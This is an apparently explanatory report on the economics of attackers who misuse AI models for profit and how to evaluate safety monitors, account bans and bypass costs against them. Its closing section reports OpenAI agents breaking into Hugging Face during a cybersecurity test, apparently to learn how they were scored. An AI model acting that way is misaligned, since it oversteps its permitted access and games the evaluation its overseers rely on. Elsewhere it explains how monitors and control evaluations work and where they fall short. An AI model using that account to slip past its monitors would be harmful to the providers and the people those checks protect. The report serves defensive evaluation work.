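# Modeling economically motivated adversaries when evaluating AI safety monitors

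## Safety monitors and attackers who work for money

A safety monitor checks an AI model's inputs, its outputs or the accounts that use it for misuse, and can block a request, flag it for review or ban the account. Companies that sell access to AI models use these monitors to guard against fraud, malware, help with break-ins and the bulk copying of a model's abilities by competitors. Some attackers act out of curiosity or spite, but many are seeking profit and continue only while they expect revenue to exceed costs. A defender can therefore stop these attackers by making misuse unprofitable, even if it remains possible. Modeling economically motivated adversaries means estimating their revenue and costs, so that a test of a monitor shows whether an attack would be profitable as well as whether it can work.

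### The exchange, the account and the group

A monitor can inspect as little as a single exchange, one request with its answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company monitors its Claude models this way. Anthropic runs a set of classifiers during the conversation, each a model that checks for one kind of violation. When a classifier flags a violation, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from answering.

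These checks run on all traffic, so they have to use little computing power. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word, instead of its text. They set the threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 5% of a sample of harmless agent activity. It then caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in their test set, while a second language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Running the classifier on one extra processor slowed output by 0.6% when 64 people were using the model at once.

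At a company with millions of honest customers, 5% would still mean a great many false alarms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the cyber safeguards on its Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but can also get in the way of legitimate users. Every threshold is a compromise between blocking misuse and disrupting legitimate use, and some misuse gets through.

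One exchange is also rarely enough to show what a customer is trying to do. Anthropic looks for patterns of violations across an account and can warn the holder or, in severe cases, close the account. As an intermediate step, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to the model's *Safety overview* (2026).

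Bans and monitoring across sessions both depend on the attacker keeping the same identity. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a defense that links a user's activity across sessions, and acknowledges that a determined attacker could move between accounts, although doing so may leave anomalies that a provider can detect. If the attacker can buy another account, he loses the price of the replacement and some time when he is banned.

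Some misuse shows up only across a group of linked accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to train their own models on Claude's answers. The laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The laboratories bought their access from reseller networks, which sell the use of AI models through pools of often fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

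In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor that pools weak signals across users caught distributed misuse about 30% earlier than standard monitors, with negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage narrowed as the honest traffic around the misuse grew very large.

### What attack success rate leaves out

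To find out how well a monitor works, its owner or an outside evaluator sends in a red team, meaning people or programs that attack the system on their behalf to find weaknesses. The red team looks for a bypass, any working method of getting misuse past the monitor. Its usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden result, and an "attempt" usually allows a fixed number of tries. (A control evaluation is a test of safeguards that assumes the AI model itself may work against its overseers, as when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors.)

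*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how attack success rate can mislead. Someone asks two models to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One model complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. If the test allows ten tries, both models score 100% and appear equally unsafe. But if every try costs the same, getting the article from the second model costs ten times as much.

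Suppose a buyer will pay five times the cost of a try for each article. The attacker makes a profit of four times the cost of a try per article on the first model and loses five times that cost on the second, so he will use only the first. An evaluator could not have predicted this from the success rates.

Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the computation needed for different attack methods can vary by orders of magnitude, so they count computation instead of tries. They borrow the older idea of a work factor, the effort an adversary must spend to break a system, and argue that a defender should aim to make attacks hard enough to deter realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness. That seems right for attackers who weigh what they spend against what they stand to gain, but it offers little protection against someone who needs only one success and does not much care how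 much they spend.

An evaluation can also understate the threat. A success rate of one in a million looks very good for the defense, but if each attempt costs almost nothing and a success brings in a hundred dollars, an attacker may still earn a decent living. A test that ends at the first forbidden answer also leaves out the attacker's later work, since he has to produce the same thing again for paying customers while the provider closes his accounts.

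### Crime as a choice

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974), the economist Gary Becker applied the economic analysis of choice to lawbreaking. In his account, a person commits an offense if its expected utility (roughly, the benefit to them of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but face different benefits and costs.

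An encyclopedia article at the legal reference site FindLaw gives a version of the condition that suits monitors well. Let W be the person's present income, g the gain from the crime, f the loss if he is caught, and P the chance of being caught. Then his expected utility is

E[U] = P · U(W − f) + (1 − P) · U(W + g)

and he goes ahead if this is greater than U(W), the utility of staying as he is. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, the condition shrinks to (1 − P)g > Pf. With an invented gain of $100 and loss of $300, crime pays as long as the chance of getting caught stays below 25%.

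A defender reduces the offender's expected profit more by raising the chance of catching him than by raising the penalty by the same proportion. At a 20% chance of getting caught, the offender in this example expects to make $20. If the chance rises by a tenth, to 22%, his expected profit falls to $12, because he pays the penalty more often and collects the gain less often. If the penalty rises by a tenth instead, to $330, he still expects $14. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed the chance of conviction mattered more than the severity of the punishment. In his own formula, the offender keeps the gain even when convicted, so the chance matters more only if offenders enjoy risk. The version above doesn't need that assumption, because an offender who is caught loses the gain.

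The second version fits better because a monitor that blocks a request takes away the gain from that request. Here P is the detection rate, the chance that the monitor catches one abusive request and the provider closes the account. The penalty f is mostly the price of a replacement account, which is mild compared with prison. Where accounts are cheap, nearly all the deterrence has to come from a high detection rate.

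Becker mainly asked how much enforcement a society should buy. Police and courts cost money, so he asked "how many offenses should be permitted", and the best number need not be zero. Providers of AI models face the same question, but they must also consider how much enforcement annoys honest customers.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Becker's offender considers one crime at a time and knows what it will bring. Much online crime consists of trying one method on a very large number of strangers, most of whom yield nothing. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) works out what difference this makes. It starts from the observation that most people on the internet ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% reused passwords across accounts. If security is only as strong as its weakest link, nearly everyone should have had an account hijacked, yet by the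 available estimates fewer than 5% did in a given year.

Their answer is that the weakest-link picture assumes an attacker who studies one victim until he finds the flaw, and two billion users cannot each have one of those. The attacker who goes after everybody gets the average result. In slightly simplified notation, his expected profit from an attack on N people is

(1 − s) · Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

where pᵢ is the chance that person i succumbs, Gᵢ is what the attacker gains from that person, s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud anyway, and C(N) is the cost of reaching all N people, including everyone on whom the attack fails. The sum has to beat the cost. That a few people in it are wide open does not help him much.

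Their example is a bank customer who uses a dog's name as a password and escapes attack because too few other customers do the same. Suppose that each account holds $100, that 1% of customers choose such a password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. A thief would then get into one account for every million people attacked, an average return of a hundredth of a cent per person. The attack is simple enough that other thieves will think of it too, and if a hundred try it, they all get into the same accounts and must share the money. Each then earns about $1 per million people attacked, and collecting the dogs' names costs far more than that, so the attack does not happen.

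*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) shows how hard it is for an attacker to pick out profitable targets in advance. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attacks to cover his costs, he has to find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. Few classifiers in any field are that good. To build one, he would need data on many profitable victims, which he lacks.

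Attackers may also pass over a workable attack when a better one is available. Researchers had found a flaw in the PIN check on European payment cards, but Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use it while European shops still accepted American cards, which lacked the check. Cards with the PIN check were safer, but total theft may not have fallen. Abuse that moves to another model, platform or method instead of stopping is called displacement. An evaluator can therefore see a low attack rate on one well-defended model even when much of the abuse has moved elsewhere.

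The term s also matters because it reduces the return on every kind of attack at once. Florêncio and Herley suggest that better fraud detection may be a bank's best investment because it protects careful and careless customers alike. Similarly, a safety monitor can work against many schemes without identifying which one a customer is pursuing, if it can detect the abuse they have in common.

Herley rejects the objection that computer crime costs so little that any return justifies it. If attacks cost nothing, he argues, everyone would be under attack all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. He also stresses that access is not the same as money. A bank can reverse transfers made with a stolen password, so the thief needs a "mule", someone who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by a route that nobody can undo. On this view, the supply of mules, not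 passwords, limits the trade. An attacker's value chain is the whole sequence of resources he needs, from access to a tool through to collecting the money. A test that looks only at the first step will overestimate the attacker.

The percentages in the dog example are suppositions, and an argument about attacks that never happened is hard to check. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams studied attacks that did happen. They reasoned that because developing an attack on a software flaw has a large fixed cost, mass attackers should mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer the easy ones, and be slow to take up new ones. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions. This supports the idea that cost limits mass attacks, although the data concern software flaws and are not direct evidence about AI models.

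Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers who know their victim, those who want revenge or fame, and well-resourced intruders who want one particular target. The weakest link does matter against these attackers.

Another reason for care, which neither paper could have dealt with, is that language models now cheaply do the work of persuading victims and writing messages based on research about them. Herley counted attacks that need this work among those that do not scale, because each new target required more human labor. An attack must still pay on average, but some schemes that lost money in 2016 may well make money now.

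### Why look at spam and click fraud

To apply any of this, an evaluator needs to know what attackers earn and how much defenses reduce those earnings, preferably for the same attack. Reports of AI misuse seldom give both. For instance, Anthropic counted the exchanges and fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns but did not report what the resellers charged.

Spam is one of the few trades where researchers measured both. In ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, recalls that his group had years of technical success against worms and viruses, but the world was not getting any more secure. Around 2006 they started to study the trade behind the attacks. In their first economic experiment, they changed the links in messages sent by a working spam network so that the links led to the researchers' own copies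 of the advertised shops. They could then count the messages sent, the visits and the attempts to buy.

The number of messages needed to make a sale determines how much each message is worth to the spammer. As Savage points out, it also determines how much mail filters must remove before spam becomes unprofitable. In the experiment, mail servers and filters discarded nearly all the messages, and only a tiny fraction of recipients tried to buy, but the volume was so great that the business could still bring in significant revenue. If anything, the experiment understated that revenue, because its web addresses stayed in use longer than real spammers' addresses do, which gave blocklists more time to catch them.

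Click fraud, in which someone collects advertising money for clicks that no interested customer made, is useful for a similar reason. The advertising networks that handle the payments also run the filters against false clicks.

Neither trade closely matches AI misuse. A spam message costs far less to send than a long session with a leading AI model costs to run, and the buyers are different people. The habit of tracing an attack all the way to the payment carries over more safely. Savage's group had concluded that their field's technical defenses played "minor roles, at best" because the field lacked an understanding of the value chain. After the experiment, they wanted to know who in the chain was keeping the profit and which parts of the chain were weak.

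## Writing the attacker's profit equation and deciding whom it fits

Suppose an attacker buys an account with an AI provider, sends abusive requests until the monitor catches one, and then buys another account. Whether this is profitable depends on three numbers. The margin per request, m, is what he earns from one uncaught request after paying for it. The account price, a, is what he pays to replace a banned account. The detection rate, q, is the chance that one abusive request gets the account closed.

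### Profit per account

The attacker's first request gets through with probability 1 − q. His second gets through only if the first did, so its chance is (1 − q)², and the chance for the third is (1 − q)³. The sum of these chances is the average number of uncaught requests that an account makes before the provider closes it:

(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + … = (1 − q)/q

At a detection rate of 1%, an account makes 99 uncaught requests on average. At 20% it makes four, and at 50% it makes one. Each uncaught request earns m and the account costs a, so the average profit per account is

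m(1 − q)/q − a

Setting this to zero and solving for q gives the break-even detection rate:

q* = m/(m + a)

If the monitor does better than q*, the attacker loses money on the average account. The rule is the same as for Becker's offender, with the margin as the gain and the account price as the loss.

Some invented figures show how far q* can move:

| Margin per request | Account price | Uncaught requests needed to pay for the account | Break-even detection rate |
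|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $2 | 100 | 1% |
| $5 | $2 | 0.4 | 71% |
| $5 | $20 | 4 | 20% |

An attacker who makes two cents per uncaught request needs 100 of them to pay for a $2 account, so he loses money if the monitor catches one request in a hundred. If he makes $5 per uncaught request, he can lose two and a half accounts for every request that gets through and still break even. The provider would then have to catch 71% of his requests, which may not be achievable. If the provider can raise the price of an account to $20, it needs to catch only 20%. The break-even catch rate depends only on the ratio of the account price a to the revenue per request m, so an evaluator who is unsure of both numbers can start by estimating how many successful requests it takes to pay for an account.

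The q in this formula is usually lower than a monitor's published catch rate because it counts only the catches that end in a ban. If a provider closed an account at every flag, the formula would also apply to honest customers. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Alfano and colleagues allowed their classifier, honest customers would complete an average of 19 pieces of work before losing their accounts. A provider therefore has to use a much stricter setting for automatic bans or have a person review flags first. Evaluators should measure q under the provider's actual ban rules.

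### Adding the cost of the bypass

Before any of this, someone has to find a bypass, and sooner or later the provider closes it. Let F be the cost of finding the bypass, T the number of days it works, and k the number of accounts the attacker uses up in a day. His profit over the life of the bypass is

Tk[m(1 − q)/q − a] − F

Against a monitor with a 20% detection rate, the attacker with a $5 margin and $2 accounts gets four uncaught requests from each account on average. These bring in $20, or $18 after he pays for the account. At ten accounts a day, he makes $180 a day. If the bypass cost him $2,000, he recovers that on the twelfth day. He makes $3,400 if the provider takes 30 days to close the bypass, but loses $200 if it takes ten.

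The monitor in this example falls far short of the 71% it would need to make each account unprofitable. Quick repairs can still make the business as a whole unprofitable, because the attacker has to pay F again each time the provider closes a bypass. Repairs deter large operations less. At 100 accounts a day, the attacker would recover the $2,000 in little more than a day, so an evaluator who assumes a small operator will overestimate how much quick repairs deter. If the attacker loses money on the average account, running more accounts makes him lose it faster.

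*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates F in dollars, by model and type of harm, for a budget-conscious attacker who looks for a reusable bypass. The estimate starts from the price of each query and how often attacks succeed, but an attacker would have to add the value of his own time.

Many attackers never pay F. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of AI use on cybercrime forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out that most cybercrime relies on ready-made tools and scripts. New kinds of exploit come mostly from academics, security companies and government services, and rarely from the criminal underground, which has no research budget. Once somebody publishes a bypass, F is close to zero for everyone who copies it, but T may be short because the provider can read the same post.

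### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that requests are independent and equally risky, that detection leads to an immediate ban, and that the provider doesn't link one account to another. Real systems violate all of these assumptions, sometimes by enough to change the result.

For a given average detection rate, the estimate of an attacker's profit is lowest when every account is assumed to face the same risk. Suppose that half of an attacker's accounts look respectable and face a 1% chance of detection per request, while the other half look suspicious and face 39%. The average is 20%, which would allow four uncaught requests per account if the risk were equal. But the respectable accounts average 99 uncaught requests each and the suspicious ones between one and two, for an overall average of about 50. If each request earns a $5 margin and each account costs $20, the attacker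 makes about $230 per account, rather than breaking even as the equal-risk calculation predicts. An evaluator who reports only an average detection rate can therefore badly underestimate the attacker's profit, and would do better to measure directly how many abusive requests accounts make before they close.

Risk can also change from one attempt to the next. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap* (2026), a blog essay on the economics of AI attacks, objects to treating attempts as independent, because AI agents can pass on what they learn and later attempts start from a better position. In that case q falls over time, but it rises if the monitor takes into account an account's earlier behavior. If the chance of a catch is 1% on the first request, 2% on the second, 3% on the third and so on, an account makes about 11 uncaught requests on average, compared with 99 if the chance stays at 1%.

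A catch often leads to a steered answer or a warning instead of a ban. If only one catch in ten costs the attacker his account, each account lasts ten times as long, and the effect on q* is the same as cutting the account price to a tenth. The $20 account is then worth no more as a deterrent than a $2 account, and the break-even detection rate goes back up from 20% to 71%. (This ignores what he spends on the blocked requests themselves, which an evaluator can add if it is large.)

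Delay can be worse, because more requests go through after the monitor flags one and before the provider acts. If the attacker's margin is $5 per request and an account costs $20, four such requests pay for the account, and any more make him money even if the monitor flags everything he sends. Slow review is therefore close to useless against high-value abuse. It is tolerable for low-value abuse. For the two-cent attacker with $2 accounts, a delay of 50 requests only raises q* from 1% to 2%.

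Linking accounts helps the defender. If an attacker spreads his requests over ten $2 accounts and one catch closes all ten, each catch costs him $20. His break-even detection rate drops from 71% to 20%, the same as if each account had cost $20. With a hundred linked accounts, it drops to 2.4%. A provider that can't make accounts more expensive may be able to get the same result by tracing connections between them, at some risk of banning honest customers who share a connection with the attacker.

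Anthropic's reported totals for the distillation campaigns against Claude average roughly 670 exchanges per account. Moonshot's part, 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, averages more than 3,000 per account. At 670 exchanges, a $2 account pays for itself if each exchange is worth a third of a cent. That average would imply a detection rate of about 0.15% per request if Anthropic had banned every account at its first catch, but the company found many of the accounts through links among them, such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing of DeepSeek's accounts. Accounts in such a group may all run undetected for weeks and then be closed at once, so a per-request detection rate is a poor model of when they get caught.

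### Cheaper labor and low-value victims

An attacker's margin is his revenue minus the cost of the request and any related work, such as studying or writing to a victim. AI has been making that work cheaper.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, look at what this does to attacks on software. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.) They use a simple equation of the same form as the one above:

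value = profit per exploit × number of people affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The last term corresponds to F. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular programs. They have also tended to attack every victim the same way, such as by locking up all the files and demanding a ransom, because finding out what each person would pay most to protect took too much human work. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models remove both limits, because attackers could use them to look for easy flaws in thousands of obscure programs and to tailor the attack to each victim.

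Suppose a victim yields $6 and the work costs $10. Nobody attacks, with or without a monitor. If AI does the same work for $1, the margin is $5, and with $2 accounts the monitor has to catch 71% of requests to prevent the attack. A victim who yields only $1.02 also becomes worth attacking, but the margin is two cents, so a detection rate of 1% is enough to protect them. The poorest new targets are therefore fairly easy to defend, as long as the attacker needs a monitored model to reach them. Victims who yield slightly less than the old cost of labor are harder to protect, because attacking them now brings in much more than the work costs.

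Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, at a cost of $270. The model flagged 54 as possibly vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19. Three of those were serious, which is $90 per serious flaw. The researchers still thought exploiting such flaws was very unlikely to be profitable at the time, because companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for reports of a common flaw of the same type.

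In another test they searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool did this for $1.50 and flagged slightly more than 300, of which just under 70% were real. A language model flagged over 600, of which more than 95% were real, but cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than $0.40. Finding blackmail material took a stronger model, which would have cost several thousand dollars to run on the whole collection. Their argument relies on the trend in prices. GPT-4o mini was better at spotting passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much.

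They also explain why unreliable AI is good enough for crime. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only 10% of his revenue. Likewise, a monitor that blocks 10% of requests and does nothing else cuts his revenue by 10%. Only the loss of accounts can make the damage much greater.

Later in 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project of the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programs, found an attack that did make a small profit. They targeted smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money, so they could measure the value of a theft directly in simulation. They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, at an average of $1.22 a run and $3,476 in total. It found two new flaws worth $3,694 together, for an average profit of $109 per flaw. Most evaluators would call its 0.07% success rate a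 failure.

When profits are this thin, a fall in costs raises them sharply. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens (the chunks of text that providers charge for) needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. If GPT-5's whole bill had fallen by as much, the profit on the same two flaws would have risen from $218 to about $2,650. However, two flaws are too few for a reliable average, and returns vary widely. Among 19 real thefts from 2025 that the models repeated in simulation, two accounted for 92% of the value. An attacker's average margin may therefore depend on a few large thefts that a short test would miss.

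The attacker also doesn't need the best model. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), a later test on smart contracts, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at exploiting flaws for $0.37 a case, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% for $4.45. An attacker who can make more with the cheaper model will leave the more expensive one even if it is still profitable. In that case, q* overstates what the monitor has to achieve to drive him away, though he will continue his attacks elsewhere.

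Hughes and colleagues searched almost 98,000 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 for evidence that criminals had taken up these opportunities. They found AI being used in large-scale, low-profit schemes that were already highly automated, such as running bots, manipulating search results and writing the opening messages of scams. They found little sign that AI had changed the technical side of cybercrime, where a ready-made script often worked for less. They also found that the safeguards on AI models were having a real effect.

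This supports the part of Carlini and colleagues' forecast about cheap labor, but so far gives little support to the part about obscure software. However, people with a profitable new method have good reason not to post about it, and costs have changed since. Vauda recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic reported finding a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system with about 1,000 runs of its Claude Mythos Preview model, which cost less than $20,000 in total, or about $20 a run. Vauda adds that cheap attempts also matter at the top of the market, where one broker offers up to $7 million for a complete set of iPhone exploits.

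### Whom the equation fits

The profit equation assumes an attacker who wants money and stops when the attack no longer makes any. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, bases that likelihood on the attackers' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. It also recommends comparing the model's cost-effectiveness with that of other methods. The profit equation handles costs reasonably well, but it assumes the attacker's intention instead of assessing it.

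People who commit fraud in bulk most closely fit the profit equation's assumptions. They repeat the same operation thousands of times, so their results settle near the average, and they can switch to another scheme when one stops being profitable. Results are much less predictable for an individual with a single account. At a detection rate of 1%, the average account makes 99 requests before one is caught, but about 63% of accounts make fewer than that, because a few long-lived accounts raise the average.

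The profit equation also fits resellers of model access well, since they have to cover their costs. However, the same accounts may carry traffic from several kinds of customer. Anthropic found one network that mixed distillation with unrelated requests, so distillation alone did not have to cover the cost of the accounts.

The profit equation fits commercial copying of models, with some adjustment. A laboratory that trains on a competitor's answers doesn't sell each answer, so the margin m has no market price. An evaluator can estimate it from what the laboratory would otherwise pay to produce or buy similar training data. The margin probably falls as the collection grows, since each additional answer is likely to teach the model less. A well-funded company can also accept losses for months to get a product out. The motive may not be wholly commercial, either. Anthropic warns that governments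 could use copied models for military purposes and surveillance, and a government that wants the result may cover the losses.

Carlini and colleagues set aside several kinds of attacker before applying their equation. Curiosity drove some early attacks on the internet, such as the Morris worm. Ideology drove others, as when hackers defaced the US Department of Justice's website in 1996. States break into systems to gather intelligence or disable an enemy's infrastructure, and the most capable already have the resources they need. None of these attackers earns revenue that a monitor could push below cost.

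Sorting attackers by what they want is better than sorting them by who they are. North Korea is a state, but Vauda cites estimates that it stole $1.34 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $2.02 billion in 2025. An operation like that responds to revenue, even if it is more patient and less afraid of arrest than a private gang.

Hobbyists are hard to fit into the profit equation for a different reason. They enjoy the work, so hours that a professional would count as a cost are part of their reward. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to the forums valued the company and the sense of identity as much as the knowledge. A hobbyist may spend weeks on a bypass that no business would pay for and then give it away, so profit-seeking attackers can use it for free. An evaluator who leaves out hobbyists because they earn no money may therefore set F too high for everyone else.

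The profit equation fits worst when an attacker wants to cause mass harm and needs only one answer to do it. He has no break-even point and is limited only by his budget. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of requests and he has $200. If accounts cost $2 each, he gets 100 tries, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If they cost $20 each, he gets ten tries and a chance of just under 10%. The account price still matters a great deal, but a monitor that would make fraud unprofitable leaves him with an unacceptably high chance of success. Real projects of this kind usually need much more than one answer, which helps the defender, and the calculation again assumes that each try is independent. For such attackers, an evaluator should report the chance of success at a given budget rather than profit.

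### Do losing operations close?

Attackers who are only after money may still misjudge the odds. One who thinks a monitor is weaker than it is will attack at a loss, which a defender relying on q* would not expect. The usual reply is that attackers don't have to calculate anything for the profit equation to apply, because losing operations run out of money and close regardless of what their owners believed.

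This is partly right, because attackers get quick feedback from bans, whereas a burglar may work for years before his first arrest. Suppose an attacker earns two cents a request, pays $2 an account and believes the detection rate is 0.5%, when it is really 2%. He expects about 200 uncaught requests and a profit of nearly $2 from each account, but he averages 49 requests and loses about $1. After 20 accounts he will have lost about $20 and will have a fair idea of the real detection rate.

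Hughes and colleagues describe cybercrime as made up of small start-ups with no outside investors to carry them through losses, where many experiments fail before they grow. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev reach a similar conclusion from theory. They argue that criminal sellers who get less benefit for their costs leave the market, or more successful ones absorb them. Their argument holds only if buyers can tell a good criminal product from a bad one, which is a strong assumption when the sellers are criminals, and they offer no data on closures.

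The most direct challenge comes from Herley and Florêncio (2008). *A Profitless Endeavor* compares phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites, to a fishery that anyone may enter. As long as phishing pays better than other work, more people take it up. The newcomers compete for the same victims, and a person who has just lost money is harder to rob again. Entry stops only when the average phisher earns no more than he could elsewhere. If better tools make phishing cheaper, more people join and the total haul can shrink.

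Herley and Florêncio suggest that some phishers persist at a loss because they are gambling on a big win, or because stories of easy money persuade them that they must be doing something wrong. More importantly, phishing can continue even if every phisher gives up, as long as hopeful newcomers keep replacing them. Experienced criminals may then make more money by selling tools to the newcomers than by using the tools themselves.

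They estimate US phishing losses at about $61 million a year, and say they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market. Divided among them, $61 million would be about $540 each. Schneier (2012), in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, quotes a later essay that similarly describes a few criminals doing well while the rest face "a relentless, low-profit struggle". The few who do well presumably help to keep the others hopeful.

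The reply is right that each operation that loses money closes, but wrong about the trade as a whole, where attacks may continue at a steady rate. A large number of attacks doesn't prove that attacking pays. Herley and Florêncio think that rising activity can even be a sign of failure, as phishers work harder for less money.

How much this matters depends on what an attacker who is losing money can do before he quits. Take the two-cent attacker with $2 accounts again, and a monitor with a detection rate of 5%, five times the break-even rate. He loses an average of $1.62 per account. If he starts with $200, he can go through about 123 accounts and make more than 2,300 uncaught requests before the money is gone. That many spam messages are a nuisance, but if each request could help to break into a hospital, the defender can't wait for him to go bankrupt. An evaluator should therefore estimate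 how many new attackers arrive and how much damage each does before quitting, in addition to checking whether q is above q*.

### When the AI is the suspected attacker

Little of the equation carries over to an AI model that may be working against its overseers. The model has no revenue or budget, so defenders can't deter it by cutting its profit or raising its costs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to want to learn how the test scored them more than they wanted to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which an equation based on individual profit would not predict. The detection rate and the number of attempts an agent can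 make before someone stops it are still useful, and a control evaluation can measure both without assigning monetary values.

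## Taking revenue and cost figures from spam and click fraud

The profit equation includes the attacker's margin, which an evaluator can start to estimate from data on spam and click fraud. Researchers have worked from inside a spam network, studied the leaked ledgers of the shops it advertised, and matched data on a network of hijacked computers with an advertising company's records.

### What a spam message earns

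*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich et al., 2008) reduced the spammer's business to three numbers: the cost of sending a message, the chance that it leads to a sale, and the profit on a sale. Outsiders could estimate the costs and profits from the prices that spam senders and online shops quoted. Nobody had a well-documented figure for the chance of a sale, because it depends on how hundreds of millions of people respond to unwanted messages. The researchers concluded that the best way to measure spam was to act as spammers themselves.

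They came close to doing so in the experiment that Savage recalled, in which his group redirected a working spam network's links to its own copies of the advertised shops. The network was Storm, a botnet (a group of hijacked computers). Most of Storm's machines sent mail and fetched their instructions through a layer of relays. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which became relays, and changed the links in the instructions that passed through. Storm would have sent the same messages to the same people anyway. Anyone who tried to check out at the copied pharmacy got an error page, and the researchers counted the attempt as a sale.

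Few teams are likely to repeat this. Savage told ;login: that other investigators found the team's harmless test program and suspected the university of helping Storm's operators. The investigators had drawn up papers for a raid on the university's machine room before the misunderstanding came to light.

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in the spring of 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
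|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The spam produced 28 orders, or one for every 12.4 million messages. They totaled $2,731.88, a little over $100 a day. The relays handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's machines, so Kanich and colleagues estimated the whole botnet's pharmacy sales at about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate, a full year's sales would have been about $3.5 million.

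The spammer would have received only about half of this as commission, and he also had to get the messages sent. Spam senders for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 and earned its sponsor about $1,400.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so presumably somebody was making money from it. Kanich and colleagues suggest that the botnet's operators ran the campaign themselves and paid only for the network's upkeep, perhaps the wages of two or three good programmers. The pharmacy mailing lists had almost the same mix of addresses as the lists Storm used to spread itself, which supports this. The same campaign could therefore be profitable for a botnet's owner but lose money for someone who had to rent one.

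### Where the money goes

A feud between two Russian operations, GlavMed and RX-Promotion, later exposed their own business records. Both sold drugs online without prescriptions, and GlavMed had a sister program called SpamIt. They or their supporters broke into each other's systems and passed the records to journalists, researchers and the police. *PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analyzes these records, which cover more than $185 million in sales.

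Because records stolen by a rival could be forgeries, the researchers compared the databases with leaked chat logs and found payments that matched the operators' instructions. Every test order they had placed with the three programs for earlier studies also appeared in the right database with the right details. They acknowledge that someone could still have altered selected entries.

All three were affiliate programs. The program ran the shop, took the payments and arranged delivery, while independent advertisers, called affiliates, brought in customers through spam or by manipulating search results. An affiliate typically received 30–40% of each sale. RX-Promotion's balance sheet for March to September 2010 shows what happened to its $7.8 million in sales:

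| Item | Share of sales |
|---|---|
| Commissions to affiliates | 38.1% |
| Drugs and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Other direct costs | 1.9% |
| Indirect costs, such as staff, servers, marketing and fines | 12.8% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

RX-Promotion's direct costs, which rise and fall with sales, added up to 70.8% of sales. Its monthly profit ranged from a loss to more than 30% of sales. GlavMed and SpamIt's operators mentioned profits of 10–20% in their chats, so RX-Promotion was probably not unusual.

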